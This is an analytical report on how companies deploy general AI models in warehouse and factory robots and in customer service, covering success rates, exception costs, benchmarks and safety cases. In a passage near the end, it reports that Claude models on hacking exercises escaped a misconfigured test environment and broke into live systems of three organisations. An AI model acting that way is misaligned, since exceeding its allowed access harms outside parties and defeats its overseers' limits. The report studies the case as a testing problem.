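Amazon designed the new robot to stow 80% of items, at 300 an hour. A person first checks each item, removes damaged goods and things the robot can't take, such as liquids, and feeds the rest to three robot cells. When all three cells run at full speed, the checker has four seconds per item. Each robot stows about as fast as a person, so one checker and three robots do the work of roughly three people. Other staff stow the items the robots can't.

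Hudson and colleagues chose specialised machines over fewer, more general robots, because specialised ones are more reliable and can work in parallel. One machine turns the item, another opens the elastic bands and a third inserts the item. The gripper has conveyor belts in its jaws and a thin metal plank that pushes other items aside. The software chooses from a fixed set of movements, such as sweeping items sideways or standing up a fallen book, and uses past results to predict which will work.

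Amazon's Robin robots, which handle packages, rely on a similar prediction. The software estimates the chance that each possible pick will succeed, ranks the picks and checks the best ones for collisions (*Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success*, 2023). It needs no information about what is in the package. *Pick Planning Strategies for Large-Scale Package Manipulation* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) reported that Robin handled up to 6 million packages a day and had handled over 2 billion in total. If one pick in 10,000 needed a person, staff would have to step in 600 times on a day with 6 million packages.

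The time lost to an exception depends mostly on whether the robot can carry on without help. At 300 items an hour, each stow takes 12 seconds. If the robot can't fit anything onto a set of shelves, it sends them away and loses at least 12 seconds, or about one stow. If one item won't fit, the robot can return it to the queue. But a jam that takes a person five minutes to clear prevents 25 stows and also takes up the person's time.

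Hudson and colleagues list jams among the interruptions to avoid, but the two jam rates below are invented for illustration. At one jam per 1,000 stows, a robot would jam six times in a 20-hour day and lose half an hour. At one per 100, it would lose five hours. Nomagic's chief scientist gave a limit of one human intervention an hour, which equals one per 300 stows at the same pace. Engineers can therefore gain a lot by teaching the robot to set a difficult item aside, which is usually much easier than teaching it to stow the item.

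### From images and an instruction to movement

A robot foundation model is a general model trained on data from many tasks, and often from many kinds of robot. Most are vision-language-action models, which take in images and text and produce movements. Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, presented one with about 5 billion parameters in April 2026. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe how it works. Suppose someone tells a robot to clean the kitchen:

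1. A high-level model looks at the scene and writes the next small task, such as "open the fridge door".
2. An image generator draws what the robot's cameras should see once it has done that, with the gripper on the handle and the door open. The words alone don't specify how to grasp the handle.
3. The main model takes in the small task, the generated pictures, recent camera images and the positions of the robot's joints. It also receives labels that ask for fast, high-quality work without mistakes.
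4. A smaller part of the model, the "action expert", produces a short sequence of commands for the joints or the gripper.
5. The robot carries out some or all of the sequence, takes new images and repeats the process.

The model learns from recordings of robots at work. Training adjusts its parameters θ to maximise the average of

log π_θ(*a* | *o*, *C*),

where *a* is the sequence of movements in the recording, *o* is what the robot observed just before, and *C* is the context, meaning the instructions, pictures and labels. In other words, the model learns to make the recorded movements likely in the recorded situation.

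The labels in *C* let the developers use bad recordings as well as good ones. If half the recordings show a careful grasp and half a clumsy one, a model without labels may learn a grasp somewhere in between. Ai and colleagues scored each recording's quality from 1 to 5 and marked the mistakes, so the model can learn from the clumsy grasps and the developers can request a 5 when the robot is working. Failed attempts are useful because they show situations that a skilled operator avoids, such as a cup that is already tipping over. Branwen made the same point about Go programs trained only on expert games.

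Broad training could help a robot handle an unfamiliar object in two ways. Its main model started as a general model of images and text, so it may recognise an air fryer even if no robot in its training data ever used one. The robot can also reuse a movement learned from other tasks, since pulling out the basket is much like opening a drawer. It can't learn from either kind of training how heavy the basket is or whether it sticks, so it may still have to find out by pulling.

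### Generalists and specialists on the same task

Ai and colleagues compared π0.7 with models that Physical Intelligence had tuned for single tasks through reinforcement learning. Without extra training for each task, π0.7 matched them at difficult jobs such as making espresso. It also folded a T-shirt on a type of robot for which it had no laundry training data, about as well as expert human operators did on their first try by remote control. That is a strong result, although the operators would probably have improved with practice.

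π0.7 also followed instructions in kitchens and bedrooms it had never seen. To load a sweet potato into an air fryer, it could follow a person's spoken instructions one step at a time. The developers could then train the high-level model on those instructions so that the robot did the job alone. The new appliance still took human effort, but much less than writing a program for it.

Google DeepMind (2025) found similar transfer between robots with Gemini Robotics 1.5. Tasks trained only on a two-armed research robot also worked on a humanoid and a different two-armed robot. However, a robot that can do a transferred task may not do it reliably. humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives DeepMind's own results for the next model, which succeeded in 74.2% of general pick-and-place attempts with simple grippers. On a humanoid, it picked things up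 from a table in 68.4% of attempts and from the floor in 45.7%. With one set of robotic hands, it succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in.

General language models can now control robots too, and some do better than systems made for the purpose. In Toropov's object-selection test, a two-armed robot succeeded 90% of the time when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra controlled it using camera images, compared with 30% under conventional control software. When Astra was limited to choosing ready-made movements from text descriptions, it succeeded only 25% of the time on an easier test. This may be because a text description can leave out the few millimetres that decide whether a grasp works. The limited choice of movements may not have been the problem, since Amazon's robots do well with a fixed set.

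Precise work is harder. 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only two of 20. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra is much better at such tasks. In tests by the robotics company XDOF on 16 two-armed tasks, with 30 attempts at each, it succeeded 41.2% of the time, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), it also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts.

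Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks general language models first and second in its index of robot control, ahead of every dedicated design. Across five benchmarks, the best system now succeeds at least 80% of the time on 43% of tasks, up from 25% of tasks three months earlier. The year before, that share had risen by only eight points. Robot tests from early 2026 therefore understate what general models can now do.

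Speed and cost still favour narrow systems for routine work. When GPT-6 Astra was used to control a four-legged robot's walk directly, at 50 commands a second, the attempt lasted five seconds because the model was too slow. Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks by supervising a controller trained for movement. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay from MIT, warns that agents that operate robots may also be less reliable than established robotic systems, which matters most where a mistake could hurt someone.

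Toropov's tests cost about $5 per attempt. A person who picks 400 items an hour for $20 costs five cents an item, a hundredth as much. The model would still cost more if a warehouse used it only for exceptions, because a worker paid $30 an hour who clears one in two minutes costs $1 per exception. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model that reaches a given benchmark score falls 13-fold each year. If the cost of running the general model on a robot fell by as much, an attempt would cost 38 cents and the model would be the cheaper way to handle an exception, provided it succeeded.

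### What 96% means on a production line

Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5 in November 2026. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls it the company's most capable vision-language-action model. DeepMind tested it on more than 200 tasks, and 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) lists some of the gains over an earlier model: the success rate rose from 0% to 93% for closing a toolbox lid, from 29% to 75% for taking a mug off a hook, and from 0% to 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

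The model has also been tested in car factories. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes a trial of Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid robots on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. The robots took loose metal brackets from a bin and placed them in containers in the order the line needed them. One model, Gemini Robotics ER, tracked the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. The robots succeeded 96% of the time in the trial, which the companies call a proof of concept.

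If that rate applies to each part, a line that handles 1,000 parts a shift has 40 exceptions. The table assumes an eight-hour shift and two minutes of a person's time for each exception.

| Success rate | Exceptions per 1,000 parts | Average time between exceptions | Staff time per shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 40 | 12 minutes | 80 minutes |
| 99% | 10 | 48 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 99.9% | 1 | 8 hours | 2 minutes |

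Eighty minutes is a sixth of a shift, so one person could look after at most six robots. A robot would have to succeed 99.2% of the time to need help only once an hour. These figures also assume that the robot notices each failure. If it puts the wrong bracket in a container and carries on, someone further down the line may fit the wrong part or have to stop work to find the right one.

Many of the 40 failures per 1,000 parts may not be rare cases. The robot handles the same few brackets all day, and some grasps simply fail. If it notices each failure and retries with the same 96% chance of success, only 1.6 parts per 1,000 still need a person. Retrying helps much less if the cause is still there, such as two brackets hooked together.

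The 96% is also hard to interpret because DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials, as 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) points out. If the robot succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 80%, which would mean 200 exceptions a shift. If it succeeded in 960 of 1,000, the true rate would probably be between 95% and 97%. The meaning of the figure also depends on what DeepMind counted as an attempt. If each attempt was a whole container of ten brackets, 96% would mean only four failed containers per 1,000 parts.

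DeepMind also did not say how fast the robots worked. A robot that takes three times as long as a person might be fast enough for a less busy part of the factory, but it could delay a busy line even if it made no mistakes.

### Robots at home

Homes lack the controlled conditions and on-site support that robots have in factories. Furniture moves, cupboards differ from kitchen to kitchen, and children and pets walk through the work area. No technician is nearby when the robot gets stuck, so the owner has to fix the problem or let a remote operator see into the house.

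Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested general language models on simulated household and light industrial work. Each model controlled a humanoid with two three-fingered hands and a head camera. For each of ten tasks, it had five practice attempts and could keep only its own notes and code from them. It was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting, layouts and task details.

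GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 61 successes in 100 attempts. Claude Fable 5.2 had 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol had 41. Astra succeeded every time at fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor, playing a melody on a toy piano and adding numbers on an abacus. But together the models got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

The abilities are uneven, which those averages don't show. A perfect score on the abacus task doesn't help someone who wants a robot to do the laundry. The perfect scores are also uncertain, because a robot with a true success rate of 74% would succeed in all ten trials about 5% of the time. The new scenes were variations on work the model had just practised, so the test also measures how quickly it learns a new task. It is weaker evidence of how a robot would handle an unfamiliar problem, such as the washing machine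 door coming off.

Progress may be fast here too. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of household challenges admits he badly underestimated what robots with cameras and simple grippers could do. He thought inserting a key and spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force, but Physical Intelligence did both with cameras alone by training on more demonstrations.

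According to the same interview, someone usually has to demonstrate a task by remote control hundreds of times to teach it to a robot. A factory can spread that work over millions of parts. A family can't reasonably demonstrate each chore 300 times in its own kitchen, so a household robot needs to apply what it learned elsewhere. It also needs to be reliable, because a robot that does 20 chores a day and succeeds at 96% of them would fail about six times a week. Some failures, such as leaving a pan on the stove, would probably matter much more to the owner than others, such as dropping a sock.

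### Buying generality to avoid reprogramming

Google DeepMind's product page for *Gemini Robotics 2.5* advertises a robot that can adapt to "unexpected, changeable, and complex tasks". Unlike unexpected tasks, which are rare cases, changeable tasks may be ordinary. For example, a manufacturer that switches to a new bracket every two months knows about each switch in advance and mainly wants it to cost less.

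Robot foundation models could make such changes much cheaper. *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026) quotes Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, as saying that a few weeks of further training greatly improved the model, and that performance dropped only slightly on the real Mercedes-Benz line. Google DeepMind (2026) says a smaller model, Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, can adapt to a completely new type of robot with a few hours of data.

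An invented factory shows how different the two motives are. It handles 500,000 parts a year and changes products six times. A conventional robot costs $40,000 to set up for each product and fails on 0.1% of parts. A general robot costs $10,000 to set up each time and fails on 4%. Leaving out the price of the robots themselves, the yearly costs are:

| Yearly cost | Conventional robot | General robot |
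|---|---|---|
| Six set-ups | $240,000 | $60,000 |
| Exceptions at $1 each | $500 | $20,000 |
| **Total** | **$240,500** | **$80,000** |
| Total if exceptions cost $10 each | $245,000 | $260,000 |

If each exception costs $1, the factory saves about $160,000 a year by buying the general robot, even though it has 40 times as many exceptions. If each costs more than about $9.20, perhaps because it stops the line, the conventional robot is cheaper. A factory that never changes its product has no reason to switch in either case.

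The Mercedes-Benz trial fits this motive best. Bracket sorting is a known job with known parts, and the developers trained the model further for that job before using it there. Loose parts vary somewhat more than parts held in a fixture, so handling variation was part of the attraction, but the published results don't suggest that rare cases were the main reason for using the model.

Warehouses have a stronger reason than factories to use more general AI for rare cases, because unfamiliar products arrive every day. Even so, Nomagic's new model dealt with the most common problems, and Amazon's robots have handled an enormous variety of items with narrow software and specialised grippers, while people take the items the robots can't handle. The case for general AI is strongest in homes, where most of the job involves unfamiliar objects and layouts, and few customers could afford a technician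 to deal with them.

The motive also affects how tightly a deployer can restrict the robot afterwards. A factory that wants cheaper set-ups needs the model's breadth mainly while engineers prepare the robot for a new product. Once it can sort the new brackets, the factory can block every other task, fix the software version and put the fence back up. A household robot would lose most of its value under the same restrictions.

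## Customer service

An AI system that answers customers doesn't have to control physical equipment, and most requests can wait a few minutes. If rare cases push deployers toward agents, the effect should be easier to see here than in cars or factories, where physical limits also constrain deployers.

### One refund, three designs

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a chat from Taobao, the main shopping site of China's Alibaba. A customer had paid 653 yuan for an item they hadn't opened, but was refunded only 598. The missing 55 yuan was a service fee, which needed a separate refund request.

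The oldest design is a menu or an intent classifier, which is software that assigns each message to one of a fixed list of topics. Each topic has a script. This customer would probably end up under "refund status", where the script would look up the refund and reply that it had gone through, which is true but doesn't help. Developers could add a rule that compares the refund with the payment, but first they have to learn of the problem, and a customer who gives up and closes the chat leaves little trace of it.

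In the second design, a language model interprets the request and fixed procedures carry out the action. The model can recognise that 55 yuan is missing, however the customer puts it, but it can't refund the fee if the only procedures are for checking a refund and starting a return. Something like this happened on Taobao. The AI apologised, the customer sent a screenshot of the refund, and the AI replied with a standard message that there was no issue. A worker then took over, found the fee and refunded it. Wang and colleagues call Taobao's system agentic, but it resolved problems by following the company's standard procedures, so it was closer to this design than to a full agent.

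A full agent would plan its own steps and act on the account. It could list every payment on the order, notice the fee, check the policy, refund 55 yuan and confirm that the money had arrived, even if nobody had written a procedure for missing service fees. But it could also refund a fee that the company is entitled to keep, pay out all 653 yuan on top of the 598, or believe a customer who invented the missing payment. Fixed procedures can prevent many of these mistakes by limiting which payments the system can make.

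How much an agent adds depends on how staff handle the requests the AI passes to them. If most of these requests end in one of 30 familiar actions, the company can turn those actions into procedures and let the model choose among them. The research firm Gartner (2026) recommends this kind of design, in which generative AI works out what the customer wants and traditional automation completes the transaction. An agent is more useful if staff keep having to combine steps in new ways.

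### Salesforce adds scripts to its agents

Salesforce, a business software company, began close to the third design and then moved toward the second. Salesforce explains that in the earlier version of its Agentforce product, a language model made every decision as it went along, from interpreting the request to choosing the action. The same request could therefore lead to different outcomes. In October 2025, the company introduced Agent Script, a language that lets developers fix some steps in advance and leave others to the model (Salesforce, 2025).

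For the Taobao refund, a script could require the agent to confirm the customer's identity and retrieve every payment on the order. The model would then work out what was wrong, and a fixed rule would determine whether the amount needed a person's approval. The customer couldn't talk the model into skipping the identity check, because the model wouldn't control that step.

The experience of Vivint, a home security company, shows why companies wanted this. According to Cygnus Alpha, Vivint told its Agentforce agent to send a satisfaction survey after every interaction, and sometimes the agent didn't. The account is second-hand, but Salesforce reports in *A Practical Guide to Reliable AI Agents That Work* that agents in its own first deployments didn't always behave as intended, even with detailed instructions.

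Sending a survey after every chat is a routine task, and the model's freedom had made it less reliable, though that freedom might help with a missing service fee. At Salesforce, then, the main pressure against full agents came from common requests. Salesforce Ben, a trade site, quotes a company representative as saying that 90% consistency "is not okay" in finance or health care. For a company with a million requests a year, 90% consistency would mean 100,000 departures from the procedure.

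*What the “Salesforce Capitulated on LLMs” crowd reveals about the chatbot fallacy* argues that Agent Script is scaffolding that makes language models safe to deploy, not an admission that they had failed, as some commentators thought. It adds that business AI never worked reliably at scale without such controls. Salesforce also argues that a lack of control had confined many agents to simple questions and low-stakes work. If that's right, scripts could lead companies to trust agents with harder requests, because scripts keep the agent from getting the most important steps wrong.

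Salesforce has an obvious interest in this account, but its engineers point to workflow tools from OpenAI and ElevenLabs that add similar structure. Salesforce writes that "for now, the script is your best friend" and expects agents to move from scripted controls to more complex work.

### Passing the same test eight times

A shop needs an agent that answers the same request the same way each time. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) measures this consistency. It comes from Sierra, a company that sells customer service agents. In each task, a language model plays a customer with a goal, and the agent must talk to the customer, look up and change records, and follow a written policy.

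*CAST* (2026) describes the retail part, which has 115 tasks in a simulated shop with 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent has 15 tools, seven of which can change records. To pass, it must leave the database in exactly the right state and give the customer all the information the task requires.

The measure of consistency, pass^*k*, is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts at the same task. If it has succeeded in *c* of *n* attempts, the estimate for that task is

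pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. The benchmark averages this over all tasks. An agent that succeeds in six of eight attempts scores 75% for one attempt, 54% for two and 21% for four. For eight it scores zero.

In 2024, leading models such as GPT-4o passed fewer than half the tasks, and they passed fewer than 25% of the retail tasks in all eight attempts. Those models are long out of date, so their scores don't show what agents can do now. Measuring success over eight attempts is still useful for much better agents. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time on every task would pass all eight attempts only 66% of the time, and it would need a 99% success rate to raise that to 92%.

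Later versions of the test are harder in some ways. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes τ²-bench, in which the customer has tools too, so the agent may have to talk someone through fixing their own phone. However, *J-tau* (2026), which presents a Japanese version, reports that the original still includes tasks that are impossible to solve or have no fixed correct result, and that it combines scores in a way that overestimates some models. Small differences in score between the leading agents may therefore mean very little.

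These tests also leave out much of the long tail. Yao and colleagues wrote each task to have a single correct outcome, whereas the return scenarios in *DRIP-R* had unclear policies and no agreed answer. A shop with only 50 products also produces few unusual cases. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) argues that simulated customers are unreliable stand-ins for real people, so they may be too easy to deal with or difficult in the wrong ways. A perfect score would show that an agent can apply a clear policy consistently, which a deployer should want to know before trusting it with an unclear one.

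### When people took over on Taobao

The Taobao study used real customers. The site has about 38,000 customer service workers, who work remotely and earn a fee per chat. In August 2024, Alibaba tested its AI system with 647 of them before rolling it out to all workers. It randomly assigned 302 to supervise the AI on some chats while handling others themselves, and 345 to handle every chat themselves. Wang and colleagues analysed 680,676 chats from before and during the trial.

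Software first sorted the chats, and only those about standardised problems, 5.8% of the total, were eligible for the AI. Alibaba thus excluded the long tail from the start. Two algorithms then monitored the AI's chats, one for signs of customer frustration and the other for requests that had moved beyond what the AI could do. Either could pass the chat to the supervising worker, who could also step in unprompted.

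Even with this selection, workers took over from the AI in 65% of its chats. The AI finished the other 35% alone, which comes to about 2% of all chats. The table compares each group with similar chats that a worker handled from start to finish.

| What happened | Share of the AI's chats | Length of chat | Customers who came back within a week | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI finished alone | 35.0% | 48% shorter | No clear change | 0.86 lower |
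| Algorithm found the request beyond the AI | 44.1% | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Worker stepped in unprompted | 12.3% | 10% longer | Perhaps 3 points fewer | 0.52 lower |
| Algorithm detected frustration | 8.6% | 50% longer | 6 points more | 0.93 lower |

The lengths differ from those in the paper because the paper gives the drop in the first row as 64.6%, which is the change in the natural logarithm of a chat's length. A fall of 0.646 in the logarithm is a 48% fall in length.

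The second row supports human fallback. When the AI reached the limit of its abilities and a person took over, customers were about as satisfied as if a person had helped them all along, although the chat was longer. A more capable agent could save labour on these requests, but the trial gives no reason to think it would improve the service.

Handovers of angry customers went badly. They came late in the chat, and workers then sent about nine messages on average, compared with ten after other handovers, and made less effort to find a solution. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers gave up on chats they thought they couldn't save. Money may also have mattered, since a quality bonus covered only chats that weren't eligible for the AI.

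The comparison probably exaggerates the damage, though. Wang and colleagues matched chats on how they began, including the type of problem and the tone of the first message. But every customer in the last row later became frustrated, while many of the matched customers presumably stayed calm, so some of the gap would have appeared even if a person had handled these chats from the beginning.

The chats that the AI finished alone are the ones that went smoothly, so this selection problem should favour the AI in the first row. Those customers still rated it 0.86 points lower, even though they came back no more often than others, which suggests that the AI solved their problems about as well. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower ratings to how the AI communicated.

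Ratings fell by 0.41 points across all chats eligible for the AI. The workers who supervised it got slightly better ratings on their other chats, up 0.09, and switched away from them less often. Those other chats were far more numerous, so across all chats the average rating showed no clear change and length fell by about 3%. Only 17% of chats received a rating. The effect on repeat contacts is also less certain than the paper's summary suggests. For eligible chats, repeat contacts rose by 2.3 points in the main analysis, too little to distinguish from chance, but by a statistically significant 2.5 points in an hour-by-hour version.

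The AI in this trial is more than two years old. A current model would probably recognise the missing 55 yuan sooner and might be much more pleasant to talk to, but it would still need a procedure or the authority to refund the fee.

### Four rates for one bot

Taobao's AI finished 35% of its own chats but only 2% of all chats, and a vendor could truthfully advertise either figure. Vendors also choose among several measures. Deflection usually means the share of customers who get by without staff, including those who find the answer on a help page. Containment is the share of the bot's conversations that end without a transfer to a person. Resolution is supposed to mean the bot solved the problem, but some companies ask the customer whether it did, while others assume it did if the customer doesn't come back.

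Suppose 1,000 customers have a problem. A help page satisfies 200, and the other 800 talk to a bot. The bot passes 240 to staff and ends 560 conversations itself. Of those 560 customers, 400 get a solution, 60 contact the company again within a week, and 100 give up.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deflection at first contact | (200 + 560) / 1,000 | 76% |
| Containment | 560 / 800 | 70% |
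| Resolution, counting silence as success | (560 − 60) / 800 | 62.5% |
| Resolution, counting only solved problems | 400 / 800 | 50% |

All four figures describe the same bot on the same day. The first three improve if the bot makes it harder to reach a person, because some customers give up instead of asking for one. Mitchell (2026) warns in *Klarna Recruits Its Own Customers as Service Reps* that service gets worse when companies treat containment and deflection as the goal.

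The mix of requests affects resolution rates as much as the definition does. A bot that only gives parcel arrival times may resolve 90% of its requests, while 30% might be a good result for one that handles disputed insurance claims. Even human workers leave many customers unsatisfied. On Taobao, where workers handled the great majority of chats, 43% of all chats led to another contact about the same problem within a week.

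### Klarna's changes of course

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, has become the standard example of a business that replaced people with AI and regretted it. In February 2024, it said its new assistant was handling two thirds of customer service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time staff. Klarna also said that repeat inquiries had fallen 25% and that conversations took two minutes instead of 11 (Fortune, 2024).

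In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had paid too much attention to cost and that the result was "lower quality". In the same interview, published in The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025), he promised that customers would always be able to reach a person. Fortune (2025) described this as a reversal. The recruitment drive began with two people, and Siemiatkowski hoped that its recruits would eventually replace the few thousand outsourced agents Klarna was using.

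However, Klarna didn't cut back the AI. Later in May 2025, Siemiatkowski said the assistant's work was equal to 800 full-time jobs, according to March (2025) in *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*. By November the figure had risen to 853, with savings of about $60 million, according to CXM (2025). These figures conflict with Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*, which says the company ended up scaling down its system.

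Those figures don't show that the AI was taking over rarer requests. OODA Loop's summary of another interview puts the AI's share of chats at two thirds about a year after launch, the same as in 2024, so the growth from 700 to 800 jobs could have come from more customers asking the same questions. Many of the questions were easy. CX Dive quotes Siemiatkowski's example, "did I pay Klarna?", which a menu could answer by looking up the account. Siemiatkowski has also admitted that Klarna's phone menus and help pages weren't especially good before, so cheaper and narrower tools might have delivered part of the savings.

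There is one sign that the assistant is moving into harder cases. Siemiatkowski, explaining how its role was growing, mentioned that at launch it couldn't tell people why Klarna had refused them certain services. Explaining a refusal is harder than confirming a payment, but it mostly takes access to the right record and careful wording, and the assistant can do it without the freedom to reverse the decision.

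By February 2026, Klarna was recruiting its own customers to work part-time in customer service. Siemiatkowski described a two-tier arrangement in which AI gives everyone cheap basic service and people provide a "VIP experience". He said satisfaction with the new recruits was "through the roof" but gave no figures.

Klarna's accounts don't show whether this saves money. Klarna (2026) reported that customer service and operations cost $58 million in the second quarter of 2026, up 14% from $51 million a year earlier. Over the same period, revenue grew 27% and the number of active customers grew 8%, so the cost fell as a share of revenue but rose about 5% per active customer. The reported cost also includes operations other than customer service.

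Klarna is now testing something closer to a full agent, but on the customer's side. In November 2026, it gave a small group of users an assistant that helps with shopping, bookings and returns, according to EconoTimes' *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group* (2026). The article describes these as routine requests, so the appeal seems to be convenience more than handling rare cases.

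### Customers who want a person

Gartner surveyed 3,566 customers, including business customers, in February and March 2026. Half said generative AI made dealing with companies easier, and 87% said it was essential that companies using it offer a way to reach a person. For those unwilling to use AI for customer service, the ability to switch to a person was the change most likely to win them over.

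People often say they want an option that they rarely use, so the 87% doesn't mean that staff have to handle most requests. But even if an AI agent could resolve every rare case, the company would still need some staff for customers who insist on a person, which limits how much it can save. Giving those staff the rare cases as well costs less than hiring a team from scratch.

In the same survey, 58% of customers who use generative AI have already had it complete a task for them, and the figure for business customers is 74%. But booking an appointment and submitting a document are common tasks, and fixed procedures can carry them out once a model has interpreted the request.

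Customers' own AI tools may do more to expose companies to the long tail. For their most recent service problem, customers were about three times as likely to use an outside tool such as ChatGPT as the company's own chatbot. Those tools can answer general questions, but customers still come to the company for transactions, account details and complicated problems. Suppose a shop's bot resolves all 900 common requests out of 1,000 and none of the 100 rare ones. If outside tools answer 500 of the common requests first, the bot's resolution rate drops from 90% to 80%. A manager who watches only that rate might buy an agent in response, even though the bot is no worse and the shop has no more rare cases than before.

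### Paying per resolution

Some vendors of customer service AI charge for each request their system resolves, rather than for each conversation or each employee who uses the software. These vendors earn more only if their systems resolve more requests, and once a system handles the easy requests, the remaining ones are harder.

Suppose the vendor charges a fee *f* for a resolution, and each attempt costs it *c* in computing. If the chance of success is *q*, an attempt is profitable for the vendor when

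*qf* > *c*.

With a fee of $1 and a cost of 10 cents, the vendor should attempt anything with more than a 10% chance of success. The deployer has different sums to do. It saves the cost of staff, *w*, minus the fee when the system succeeds, but a failed attempt costs it *d* in extra staff time and annoyed customers. It gains from an attempt only when

*q* > *d* / (*w* − *f* + *d*).

If staff cost $6 per case, as in the invented company described earlier, and a failed attempt costs $2, the deployer gains from an attempt only when the chance of success is above 29%. On a request with a 20% chance, the vendor makes an average of 10 cents per attempt and the deployer loses an average of 60 cents. Cheaper computing widens the gap between the vendor's threshold and the deployer's. If *c* fell 13-fold, the vendor would profit from attempting requests with a 1% chance of success, but the deployer's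 threshold would not change.

This kind of pricing also gives vendors a reason to prefer general systems to patches, because a request that one shop gets 25 times a year earns them at most $25.

The contract has to define a resolution, and the vendor benefits from a loose definition. In the example with 1,000 customers, the bot solved 400 problems. If the contract counted a customer's silence as a resolution, the vendor would be paid for 500, a quarter more, because 100 people gave up.

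The vendor also has a reason to want more authority for its agent. If the agent has to pass the 55-yuan refund to a person to approve, the vendor may lose its fee. If the agent can issue the refund itself, the vendor collects its fee even when the shop didn't owe the money, because the customer will still gladly confirm that the problem is solved. A shop could make the vendor repay wrong refunds, which would give the vendor a reason to leave doubtful cases to staff.

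## Keeping a general system's authority limited

A company that buys a general model for its rare cases still decides what the model is allowed to do. A shop's model might be able to interpret every customer request but have permission only to look up orders. Such limits restrict the model's usefulness slightly on ordinary requests and much more on unusual ones, so a company that bought the model for its rare cases has a constant reason to relax the limits.

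### What a narrow system offers that a general one doesn't

The deployer of the parcel sorter described earlier knows what inputs to expect, can test examples of each, and can be sure that a mistake will only misplace a parcel. A deployer loses most of these advantages when it switches to a general agent that answers customers and changes their accounts.

Even a partial list of risky conditions helps a great deal with testing. *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (2026) describes a method in which engineers, with help from a language model, list risky conditions within a self-driving car's operating domain and test those first. On pedestrian-detection software, this found 98.5% of critical failures, compared with 34% for randomly selected tests. The method can't find failures under conditions missing from the list, and nobody could list everything a customer might type.

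Testing also gives less assurance about a general system than about a narrow one. If a system passes *n* tests without a failure, and the tests are a fair sample of its work, its failure rate is very likely below 3/*n*, so 3,000 clean tests would put the parcel sorter's rate below 0.1%. The same number of tests on a general agent gives that assurance only for requests like the ones tested. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) argues that in open settings, testing can narrow the gap between the test and the real world but can't certify that it has closed. There are often too many conditions to test them all, many are too costly or risky to try, and some arise only after release.

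An agent's mistakes can also affect systems outside its task. The same paper describes a review of 141,006 test runs of Anthropic's Claude models. In three of them, models working on hacking exercises reached the internet through a misconfigured test environment and got into the live systems of three organisations. Their instructions said they had no internet access, and they treated the real systems as part of the exercise. At that rate, a trial of 10,000 runs would have had about an 80% chance of missing the problem.

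### What a safety case can still establish

A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace the method to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says a safety case needs an objective, an argument, evidence and a scope, meaning the conditions under which the argument holds.

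Suppose a shop wants to show that its refund agent can't lose more than $10,000 a day. The payment system rejects any refund above $200 and stops after 50 refunds each day. The shop has to show that both rules work and that the agent has no other way to move money. The limit then holds whatever customers ask, including requests nobody has thought of. Showing that the agent treats every customer fairly is much harder, because that depends on how the model behaves in cases nobody can list.

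Traditional safety cases assume clear system boundaries, known kinds of failure and a design that stays the same after approval. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) draws on a review of 112 studies to explain why general models and agents don't fit these assumptions. Developers discover some of a model's abilities only after training it, its behaviour changes with its instructions and tools, and a supplier may update it outside the deployer's control.

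Lee and colleagues recommend conditional claims, which state the context and controls they depend on, as the refund claim does. A deployer can also make a comparative claim, such as that the agent is no worse than its staff. This is useful for rare cases with no agreed answer, because senior staff can compare the agent's decisions with a colleague's without knowing which is which. The staff may be a weak standard, though, since nobody formally certified them either.

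Feakins and colleagues criticise safety cases for advanced AI that rest mainly on a failure to find problems before release. Engineers make an aircraft safe through decisions taken throughout its design, and test flights are only part of the evidence. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a case written to justify a decision already made.

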